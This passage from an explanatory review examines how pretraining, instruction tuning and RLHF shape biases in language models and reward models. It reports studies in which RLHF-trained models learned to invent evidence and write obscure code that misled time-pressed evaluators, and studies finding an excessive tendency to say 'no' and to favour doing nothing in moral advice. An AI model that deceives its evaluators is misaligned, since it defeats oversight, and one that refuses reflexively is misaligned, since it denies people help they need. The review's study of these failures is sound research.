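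Training can also have the opposite effect. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared how often two independent answers from a model match with how often two answers from the people it is supposed to represent match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people. On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four models tested started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were too uniform. On programming problems, where the researchers measured how similar two programs were, the same models started between 0.74 and 1.64, so some were too varied. After enough further training on human answers, the ratios moved towards 1 from both sides.

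This result doesn't conflict with the typicality formula, because the training imitated people's answers and didn't use their choices between answers. Skobelev and colleagues treat typicality bias as a separate mechanism that persists however much preference data is collected, whereas the errors they study shrink as data grows. Their result counts against the idea that language models inevitably become narrow, whatever data they are trained on.

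One study suggests that when training makes a model's writing more predictable, the model doesn't necessarily come to prefer predictable writing as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two model families through training and measured how well an unrelated base model could predict each word of their stories. The stories became more predictable, by 7% to 9% in one family and about 24% in the other. But when the same models were asked which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one rose by less than one percentage point. The study used only ten story prompts, so it can't rule out a rise of about five points on the pairs that differed most in predictability. The models were also small and judged only fiction, and the result isn't direct evidence about human raters.

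### Typical pictures that are wrong

In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) tested whether the automatic scoring methods that developers use to judge how well a generated picture matches its description favor typical pictures over correct ones. One description calls for an animal beside a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch. The incorrect picture shows a cat, which most people would consider a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. A scoring method passes if it ranks the correct picture higher.

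Six people judged 900 such pairs, and the majority chose the correct picture in most of them. Three of the automatic scores had learned from human feedback, and they did far worse:

| Who or what chose | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human judges | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| ImageReward (trained on human feedback) | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| PickScore (trained on human feedback) | 32% | 34% | 31% |
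| HPSv2 (trained on human feedback) | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| CLIPScore (compares image and text, without human ratings) | 25% | 28% | 32% |

PickScore and HPSv2 scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so they rated the typical but wrong picture above the correct one more often than not. The table gives two reasons to doubt that this bias came from the people who provided the feedback. Human judges mostly got these pairs right, and CLIPScore, which wasn't trained on human ratings, failed about as badly. It is more likely that the bias toward common images came from pretraining and that the feedback failed to remove it.

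The question raters are asked may also matter. Roy and colleagues asked their judges which picture better matched the description, which directs attention to details such as the number of branches. Someone asked which picture they prefer might reasonably choose the cat. Raters who can spot an error may not penalize it unless the instructions tell them to look for it.

Similar evidence exists for text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two families of base model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and finds systematic differences in the values they favour. The researchers traced these differences to the probabilities that the base models assign to words. When they trained their own reward models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data, the differences persisted, and the raters can't explain them because they were the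 same for both families. A bias in a reward model therefore doesn't by itself show that the raters share it.

### Length, lists and jargon

Raters respond to features that have little to do with whether an answer is right. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 106 people rated AI responses, half by reading and half by listening. Both groups gave higher ratings to longer responses and to whichever response came second. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also finds a consistent but modest preference for longer answers in human preference data. Some of this preference is probably sensible, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. The order of the answers has no bearing on their quality, but developers can cancel its effect by randomising which answer comes first.

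In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate style from content. They studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate that feature while changing as little else as possible. An answer about the benefits of exercise, for example, might gain phrases such as "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair of answers, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models.

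The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. The rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for list formatting, which people liked too. Overall, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, while the reward models clearly favoured them: across all five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

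The researchers then looked for the source of the preference in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, the one with the list won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as human choices, although Zhang and colleagues class the same collection as a hybrid of human and other labels. The preference for jargon in these examples was small, and the reward models seem to have greatly amplified it.

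A reward model can favor lists more consistently than raters do even if it learns their preference correctly. Suppose it gives lists exactly the right bonus, ln(0.655/0.345) ≈ 0.64 points. When two answers differ only in formatting, the one with the list always scores 0.64 points higher, so the reward model picks it every time, even though raters picked it only about two times out of three. The reward models in the study chose the more structured version in 89.5% of cases, less than the 100% this simple account predicts. Comparing how often a reward model and raters choose something can therefore make the reward model look more biased than it is.

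Jargon needs a different explanation, because reward models and the majority of people often chose different answers from the same pair. In ordinary preference data, technical vocabulary probably appears more often in answers by a model that had something technical to say. Raters who chose those answers may have been rewarding the substance. A reward model that picks up the vocabulary instead will give a high score to an answer with needless jargon, as in the experiment. Here the raters' choices were mostly fine, and the error arose because the data contained too few answers with jargon but no substance, or substance but no jargon. Flattery may work the same way in LLM judges, which are language models that rate answers in place of people. The judges in the study preferred the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, while people chose it about half the time.

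This mechanism could matter more than any single style when the correct answer differs from the one people tend to give. A confident, well-formatted explanation of the wrong answer to the disease-test problem, 95%, has the features that usually accompany good answers. If the correct answer has more qualifications and a less tidy layout, a reward model may score the wrong one higher even when a careful rater would not.

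### Raters who defend a choice they didn't make

*Aligning to Illusions* is mainly about instability, which is a different problem from bias. Its author, Wenbin Wu, adapted an experiment on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice for the alternative. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and 87% of the switches went unnoticed.

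Wu recruited 50 people online for a standard rating task. They read a request, saw two AI responses side by side and picked the better one. The next page showed a response under a heading identifying it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, this was the response they had rejected. The page had no A or B label and didn't show the other response.

Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 switches (95% confidence interval: 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen a response that explained Lucifer's association with the morning star by linking the name to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other response, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". However, some justifications fitted the response that the participant had originally chosen,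 and 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards.

The switch happened after participants chose, so an ordinary rating platform would have recorded their original choices correctly, and the 91% isn't an error rate for training data. Some participants may also have noticed something odd and not bothered to object. The experiment shows that many raters don't clearly know why they preferred one response, so they would probably choose differently on another day. Participants' choices matched the existing labels for the same comparisons only 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. According to Wu, even the researchers who made the dataset agreed with its raters only 63% of the time.

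Unstable choices of this kind act like the random errors in the previous section. They shrink the learned gap but don't reverse it, because they don't systematically favour the wrong answer. The checker shadow illusion is nearly the opposite case, because people who see it would give the same wrong answer tomorrow and would easily recognise it as their own.

Wu then tested how unstable labels would affect a reward model by training models of two sizes on a public preference dataset, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped in a random share of the pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, a change few developers would notice. But the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

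The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. In one test, Wu swapped 30% of the labels, all from the pairs with the smallest score gaps, where the answers were hardest to tell apart. The smaller reward model then reversed its preference on 40% of comparisons, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the same number of labels from the pairs with the largest gaps. Swapping half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them, led to reversals on 44%. Choice blindness should be most common on close pairs, so real instability may do more harm than its overall rate suggests. But this test went further than real instability would, because swapping every label in a recognisable group of pairs is a systematic error that a reward model can learn as a pattern.

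In a final test, a language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 requests, and the corrupted reward models selected the responses they scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored those selections. With half the labels swapped, choosing the highest-scoring of many responses was no better than choosing one at random. The corrupted model's own scores still rose steadily as the number of responses to choose from grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the responses were improving.

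Noise in the labels can also increase a reward model's bias. In the smaller reward model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Swapping half made the labels random, so they couldn't have taught the model to favor long answers. Evidently the model already had a bias towards length, from pretraining or from the way it was built, and training on good labels had reduced it.

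### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead

The studies so far examine raters and reward models separately. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how human feedback shapes a model and how that model then affects people. They cite evidence that people in a hurry rely on shortcuts. Hosking and colleagues (2023) found that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, and other work found the same for flattering and wordy ones. If a reward model learns these weaknesses, Wen, Zhong and colleagues argue, a language model trained on it could become more convincing without becoming more correct.

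The researchers tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments about such stories, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares chatbots. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot, people checked programs with about two simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward agreed with human judgements almost as well as people agreed with each other.

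They then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or students, to judge the answers about stories, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per story question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes per program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

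| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. On the stories, the trained models learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to make consistent but false arguments. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and failed in places people seldom looked.

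The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% was worse than the 50% they would have gotten by guessing between their two options. Errors in that setting rose by 15.6 points, while approval rose by only 6. If correctness stayed the same, wrong answers gained about 11 points of approval and correct answers lost about 5. The errors probably came from a blind spot rather than a shared intuition, since people who had read the same stories without a time limit could agree on the right answers.

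Critics who had planned to build on this work found in its code that the story experiment cut each story to its first 482 tokens during RLHF, while a typical story ran to about 5,000. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to answer the questions, and it classified 86% to 89% of cases as insufficient. The reward models received none of the story. The language model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so training could reward little besides persuasive argument. When the critics repeated the original training, the resulting model gave the same letter, A or B, as its answer to about 98% of questions.

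They then reran the experiment with the general reward model and gave both models the full story. This required a newer language model that could read longer texts, which they also told to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to 50%. To find out which change was responsible, they removed the full stories but kept the newer model and the new instructions. Accuracy then stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward went up. The full stories therefore account for most of the gain, while the original decline may have depended on the particular model or the wording of its instructions.

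Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They regard the deception of human evaluators as unintended because they hadn't instructed or trained the models to deceive anyone. They added that widely used training software commonly cuts texts short, and that not every company can afford to train on long documents. A reward model that wasn't given the story was meant to represent people who don't have time to check a long source.

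That last comparison is only partly convincing, because someone with three minutes can still search a story for a quotation and find that it isn't there, as the study's own evaluators could. The experiment more closely matches cases where raters never receive the source at all, which the theory of partial observability describes. Such ratings are common enough for the experiment to be informative about them, but it doesn't show that RLHF misleads people when raters can check the facts.

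The critics accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the story experiment with the task-specific reward model, so the figures in the table remain the only direct measurements of how such models affect people. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment, where about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, which may have made the programs odder and harder to read. But the reward in that experiment was still tied to correctness, because it depended on the two easiest tests, which any correct program has to pass. Those tests covered about as much as the human evaluators checked, and the trained model's remaining mistakes were the ones that neither the tests nor the evaluators caught.

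## Whether language models get human biases from pretraining or from tuning

Wen and colleagues could measure the effect of RLHF because their tasks had known answers. Many cognitive biases appear in questions that have no right answer, such as how much of a budget to spend on advertising. Researchers test for these biases by asking a question twice, changing only a detail that shouldn't matter, and checking whether the answer changes. This test works on both base and tuned models, so it can help show which stage of training a bias comes from.

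### Scoring a bias

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases with pairs of prompts. Each pair has a neutral control prompt and a treatment prompt, which adds the element that sways people. One set of pairs tests anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their next estimate towards it.

In one anchoring item, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who has to allocate a budget for promoting a new service package on social media. The control prompt asks which allocation level the manager chooses and lists eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treatment prompt is identical except that it first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Suppose a model chooses 40% in the control and 60% in the treatment. In the simplest version of the formula,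 its score is

(treatment answer − control answer) / larger of the two = (60 − 40) / 60 ≈ 0.33

Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the answer moved in the direction typical of people. A fuller version of the formula uses each answer's distance from a reference value. With the anchor as the reference, the control answer is 47 points away and the treatment answer is 27 points away, so the score becomes (47 − 27) / 47 ≈ 0.43. Because the formula divides by the larger number, equal shifts can also get different scores. In the simple version, a move from 10% to 20% scores 0.5 and a move from 80% to 90% scores 0.11. The sign of a score is therefore easier to interpret than its exact size.

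The full benchmark has 30,000 pairs, five for each bias in each of 200 management scenarios. The average anchoring score was 0.39, and individual models scored from −0.05 to 0.67. Most of the other biases also had positive averages. The averages were strongly negative for status-quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are) and the disposition effect (selling winning investments too early and keeping losing ones). The models tended to favour change on both.

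A positive score doesn't always indicate a mistake. A manager who hears "Do you intend to allocate more than 87%?" could reasonably take the number as a hint about what is normal. *CogBias* (2026), a newer benchmark, compares a high anchor with a low one, so both prompts contain the extra question and only the number differs.

A model can have a bias score near zero without having sound judgement. The smallest model that Malberg and colleagues tested, Llama 3.2 1B, had surprisingly low bias scores, but it also failed to choose an option in 33% of cases. A model whose answers don't depend on the question will score about zero on average, as random guessing did in the same study. This makes any comparison with base models harder, because they often handle direct questions badly.

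Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, similarly tested 45 models for eight biases and found answers consistent with the human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Surveys like these establish that finished models show many human-like biases. Researchers have to compare versions of the same model to find out where the biases come from.

### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

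Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Instructed to Bias* (2023). They tested three biases. Their score is the share of treatment prompts on which a model picks a target answer minus the share of control prompts on which it does. A model that picks the target on 90% of treatment prompts and 70% of control prompts scores 0.20.

The decoy effect is a change of preference caused by adding an option that nobody should want. In the control, the model chooses between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone with a rating of 60. The treatment adds a third phone that is more expensive and lower in quality than the $350 one, say $400 with a rating of 50. People then choose the $350 phone more often because it looks like a good deal next to the third.

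The certainty effect is a preference for guaranteed outcomes. In the control, people choose between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. They tend to take the first, which is worth $800 on average against $750. The treatment multiplies both chances by four, giving an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000. The first option is still worth more on average, $3,200 against $3,000, but many people switch to the second. Either option could suit somebody, but switching is inconsistent because multiplying both chances by the same number shouldn't change which option is better.

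Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. One example is the argument "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent." The conclusion is true, but the argument is invalid because the premises would still be true if all the transparent gems were rubies. People reject the same argument more readily when it is about invented things such as "zint" and "thade". The study's two belief scores, one for valid arguments and one for invalid arguments, use cases where belief and logic agree. They measure how much more often a model judges an argument correctly when it is about real things than when it is about invented ones.

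| Model | Decoy, dearer target | Decoy, cheaper target | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3, instruction-tuned | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3, with RLHF as well | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, base | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, instruction-tuned | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
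| Mistral, base | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

These models are now several generations old. The T5 and Mistral results are the clearest evidence about instruction tuning because, according to Itzhak and colleagues, the tuned versions had no other training after the base model. The certainty effect and belief bias grew stronger in both families, although the increase in T5's certainty effect wasn't statistically significant. The decoy results were mixed. Flan-T5, the tuned version of T5, chose the more expensive product almost every time even without a decoy, so adding one could hardly make it choose that product more often.

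It is less clear that tuning created the biases. The original GPT-3 picked the last option in the decoy questions almost regardless of what the options were, so its negative scores don't measure how it weighs price and quality. A model that only guesses whether arguments are valid will score about zero for belief bias, and among the GPT-3 models, accuracy on the arguments and belief bias rose together. Tuning may have taught the models to engage with the questions, which exposed biases the base model already had. The researchers also had to measure the two kinds of model differently. They took the tuned models' answers from generated text, but compared the probabilities of the possible answers for base models.

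One of the study's checks supports this doubt. The researchers put a few unrelated examples before each question, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one, to show the models what an answer looks like. The base Mistral model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the 0.29 its tuned version scored without examples, so instruction tuning apparently wasn't needed to produce this bias in Mistral. The scores of the base GPT-3 and T5 models stayed low even with examples, so the same explanation may not apply to them.

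### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested the competing explanations directly. They started from two open models whose scores had moved in opposite directions after tuning. On valid arguments, T5-11B's belief score rose from −0.03 to 0.50, while OLMo-7B's fell from 0.04 to −0.32. The negative score means OLMo recognised valid arguments more often when they were about invented things, the reverse of the human pattern. Certainty scores also diverged, rising from 0.09 to 0.17 for T5 and falling from 0.00 to −0.13 for OLMo. On invalid arguments, though, both models' belief scores rose.

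T5 had learned from Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format, and OLMo from Tulu-2, a smaller set of conversations with an assistant. Either the datasets or the base models could explain the difference. To separate these explanations, the researchers tuned each base model on each dataset, which they call cross-tuning. The two models tuned on Flan should resemble each other if the data determine the biases, and the two versions of OLMo should if the base model does.

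They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases. These were the 30 from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark plus the certainty effect and belief bias on valid arguments. The average belief scores were:

| Base model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
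| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Changing the base model moved the score by about 0.3, compared with 0.02 or 0.03 for changing the dataset. In this case, whether the score is positive or negative clearly depends on the base model.

To compare all the biases at once, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and measured the distances between models. Models with different base models were on average about 12% further apart than models with the same base model. For models trained on different datasets, the difference was about 4%. An algorithm given the more detailed scores, but no information about how the models were trained, sorted the models into two groups that matched their base models with two exceptions.

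The base model mattered more than the dataset, though grouping by either produced only loose clusters. On the silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are compact and far apart and about 0 when they overlap, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by dataset 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Much of the variation came from neither source. Three runs of T5 on the same Flan data scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias, which is favouritism towards one's own group. A researcher who tuned T5 only once and got the third result would have reported a strong bias that the other two runs lacked. The 2023 comparisons rest on one tuned model each, so their smaller differences deserve little weight.

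The experiment may also understate the effect of the tuning data. To save computing power, the researchers trained a relatively small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and used only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. When they retrained T5 on Flan this way, its belief score reached 0.10, compared with 0.50 for the original Flan-T5. If the procedure reproduces a fifth of the original effect, swapping datasets will probably seem to matter less than it would after full training. Itzhak and colleagues partly answer this objection with six models based on Llama 2 and Mistral, which other groups had fully tuned on two conversation datasets. These models also clustered by base model, but those groups hadn't controlled for other differences.

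The experiment also can't separate the effects of pretraining text from those of model size and architecture, because OLMo and T5 differ in all three. It therefore doesn't establish that the models picked up their biases from mistakes in human writing. Swapping Flan and Tulu-2 is also a weak test of what happens when most of the tuning examples share a consistent error, because neither dataset was designed to contain one.

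The two studies are compatible. The first found that scores often rise after instruction tuning. The second found that the base model affects which biases appear, and in which direction, more than the choice between two ordinary instruction datasets does. Neither study cross-tuned models on preference data, so the second does not directly show how raters' choices affect these biases.

### What preference training adds

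According to the derivation given earlier, an error that raters share enters the model during preference training, when the model learns from choices between responses. To isolate the effect of that stage, a researcher has to compare an instruction-tuned model with the same model after preference training. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot shows only the combined effect of instruction tuning and preference training.

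Two GPT-3 models in the 2023 study come close to the right comparison. text-davinci-002 had instruction tuning, and text-davinci-003 had RLHF as well. The certainty score was much higher for text-davinci-003, at 0.67 against 0.24 for text-davinci-002. Belief bias rose from 0.55 to 0.65 on invalid arguments but hardly changed on valid ones, going from 0.19 to 0.21. Both models could answer questions in words, so the researchers measured them in the same way, which removes one of the problems with comparing base and tuned models.

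OpenAI didn't publish the details of either model's training, and Itzhak and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether RLHF alone caused the change. Random variation could also be a cause. In the cross-tuning experiment, the standard deviation of the certainty score across seeds ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the combination. That experiment used different models, but as a rough guide, a rise of 0.43 is too large to be chance, while a rise of 0.02 or 0.10 could easily be.

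GPT-4's results don't clarify whether the biases come from pretraining or tuning. On a version of the test with one example in each prompt, GPT-4 scored 0.20 for the certainty effect, compared with 0.43 for text-davinci-003. But it scored 0.38 for the decoy effect with the more expensive target, where text-davinci-003 scored zero. GPT-4 also had RLHF, along with extra training on mathematical reasoning and an unknown number of other changes, and its base model was never public.

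The second comparison of pretrained and tuned models is about language. In *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, Contreras Kallens and colleagues (2024) tested the original GPT-3 davinci, an instruction-tuned version and an RLHF version on subject-verb agreement, judgements of whether a sentence is acceptable, and knowledge of everyday events, and compared the results with people's. The RLHF model was significantly more human-like than the others, including in the errors it made. It was also less certain on items where people disagreed with each other.

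This is the most direct support here for the idea that human feedback passes on human errors. In a typical subject-verb agreement error, a person writes "the key to the cabinets are missing", making the verb agree with the nearer noun. Raters seem unlikely to have taught the model this error by choosing it, since most would probably prefer the correct sentence if they noticed the difference. The feedback may have made the model more human-like in some general way, with the errors as a side effect. Both comparisons also depend on OpenAI's training of GPT-3, so any change other than RLHF in the last step could have affected both results.

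In contrast, an earlier study by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) found that human-like intuitive errors emerged as language models grew larger but largely disappeared in ChatGPT, which had been trained with RLHF. Preference training therefore doesn't always make a model repeat people's first thoughts. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because ChatGPT differed from the earlier models in several ways.

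The type of puzzle may also matter. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and most people's first answer is that the ball costs 10 cents. A rater who sees the answer "5 cents" with its working can quickly check it ($1.05 + $0.05 = $1.10). Raters who would make the mistake themselves may therefore still choose the correct answer, in which case their feedback would reduce the error. With the argument about Linda, however, most of the students saw the valid argument and still found the invalid one more convincing. The effect of feedback depends more on how often people pick the wrong answer from a pair than on how often they would give it themselves.

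Even if preference training passes on errors, the base model should still strongly affect the result. For example, one base model might give a biased answer 2% of the time and another 30%. Both are then trained on the same preference data, in which 75% of raters choose the biased answer. With λ at 0.5, the formula from the earlier derivation multiplies the odds of the biased answer by 9 in both cases, so the first model gives it about 16% of the time and the second about 79%. A researcher who compared only the finished models would correctly attribute the difference to pretraining, but the raters would still have caused most of the biased answers in both.

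### A bias that people don't share

Moral questions are a useful test because tuned models show a tendency there that people mostly lack. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with people in three experiments. The first used 22 dilemmas and a representative US sample of 285 people. The second had 474 participants, and the third had 491 and used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models in the first experiment as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1.

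The first bias was omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, which was stronger in the models than in people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives figures for questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job that you hate but that does a lot of good. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

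This appears to conflict with Malberg and colleagues' result that models lean towards change. But one test involves a manager considering a business decision, while the other involves someone who might cause harm by intervening, and a model may well be cautious in one setting and not in the other. What psychologists call one bias may be more than one tendency in a language model.

The second bias was towards answering "no". Models tended to say "no" both when asked if they approved of a course of action and when asked separately if they approved of its opposite. On the Reddit dilemmas, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models, according to 404 Media.

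In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of both biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chat version, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments to predict what people choose. Dolan reports that the chat version showed both biases strongly and the other two showed neither.

The comparison suggests that something in Meta's chat tuning produced the two biases in Llama 3.1. Centaur strengthens this conclusion, because a different kind of further training didn't have the same effect. But Meta's chat tuning includes both instruction tuning and preference training, and the comparison doesn't separate them. It also covers only one model family, and the base model may again have shown no bias partly because it had difficulty with the questions. Cheung and colleagues write only that the biases "likely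 arise" from tuning for chatbot use.

The models can't simply have copied the yes-no bias from people, since people hardly have it. Raters could still have contributed to it without sharing it. Chatbot developers want their models to refuse harmful requests, and "no" is the right answer to many of them. A model could learn from those examples that "no" is generally safer and apply this to dilemmas where it makes no sense. None of these studies tested that explanation. It resembles the account of jargon in reward models, where raters' individual choices may have been reasonable and the model learned the wrong lesson from them.

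Yes-no bias in models' moral judgments may have little to do with morality. A yes-or-no answer combines a verdict, a word and a position in the list of options, and Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these by varying the wording, order and labels independently. Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent models with 20 dilemmas. The largest apparent bias was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its reasoning mode. Of this, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for whichever option came last. A moral view shared by raters would not explain the preference for the last option. When the options had neutral labels, the model had no measurable preference for rejecting a proposal over accepting it. In some newer models, the ordinary test showed almost no bias, but Huang's finer test showed a tendency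 to affirm whatever the question proposed.

Preference data are poorly suited to catching this kind of fault. A rater who reads "Should I quit?" and approves of a thoughtful "no" can't see that the model would also answer "no" to "Should I stay?". Both answers may deserve a high rating, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares them. Standard preference comparisons don't do this, because they pair two answers to the same question. More raters, or more careful ones, would miss it too. Maier, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan that people's ratings are therefore insufficient and that developers should use methods from cognitive psychology to test models for inconsistent answers.

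## Probability puzzles and decision biases in current models

Most studies that trace biases to a stage of training used models now several years old. Newer models may have lost those biases, kept them or picked up different ones. Tests on finished models can show which of these happened, but not which stage of training caused it. On judgement questions, recent models often don't make the errors people make, and some err in the opposite direction. They nearly always answer famous probability puzzles correctly, but many fail when the puzzle is changed so that the famous answer no longer applies.

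### Biases that run the other way

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models from four developers on six biases. It used 30 vignettes from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each bias, and made 12,350 model calls. As before, a positive score means the treatment moved the answer in the direction typical of people. Here a score of 1 or −1 would mean a shift across the whole answer scale.

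| Bias | How people err | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Their estimates move towards a number they have just seen | 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Availability | They overrate the likelihood of things that come easily to mind | −0.04 | −0.07 to 0.01 |
| Escalation of commitment | They continue a failing project because they have already invested in it | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
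| Confirmation bias | They favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
| Framing | They choose differently when the same outcomes appear as losses instead of gains | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Loss aversion | They give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.59 | −0.91 to 0.03 |

Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans, and it did so in every model. For framing, escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion, every model's average effect was negative, meaning opposite to the human bias. Because each bias was tested with so few vignettes, Kraishan treats only the anchoring and framing results as firmly established. The average effect was largest for loss aversion, but results varied widely across its five vignettes.

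A model that simply copied people's choices would have positive scores, and a poor copy would have scores closer to zero. Neither would reliably shift in the opposite direction, so the framing result needs another explanation. Kraishan suggests that heavy preference training may have pushed models past neutral. For example, raters who reward answers that sound rational could teach a model to react against a cue that sways people. Feedback would still be the cause, but the model would have learned what people approve of instead of how they choose. The experiment can't test this idea because it didn't include the same models before preference training.

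A bias that runs opposite to the human one is still an error. The models' answers changed with the wording even when the outcomes were the same, just as people's do. A developer who checked only for the human pattern would miss the problem.

Five vignettes provide limited evidence, because a bias can change direction from one scenario to the next. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal in Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that chooses between set options and gives each a probability. Describing the outcomes as losses raised the probability Jev gave to the risky option by about 34 percentage points in the classic framing problem, but lowered it by about 11 points in an edited version. Kraishan's study also left out the strongest models of late 2026. It included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025.

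Malberg and colleagues found mostly positive scores on the full benchmark. Kraishan used newer models, fewer items and ten samples of each answer, and can't tell which of these changes explains the difference in results.

Knipper and colleagues surveyed 45 models and found answers that fit the human bias in every one. This need not contradict the reversal, because their score counts only such answers, so a model that leans the other way looks resistant to the bias. The results vary widely by type of bias. GPT-4.1 gave the biased answer in about 1% of cases for confirmation bias and 47% for representativeness, the tendency to judge likelihood by resemblance, as in the Linda problem. Larger models were generally less biased, though the gains levelled off above about 32 billion parameters. More detailed prompts reduced most biases but made one worse, the tendency to explain people's behaviour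 by their character instead of their circumstances.

### Mistakes that people don't make

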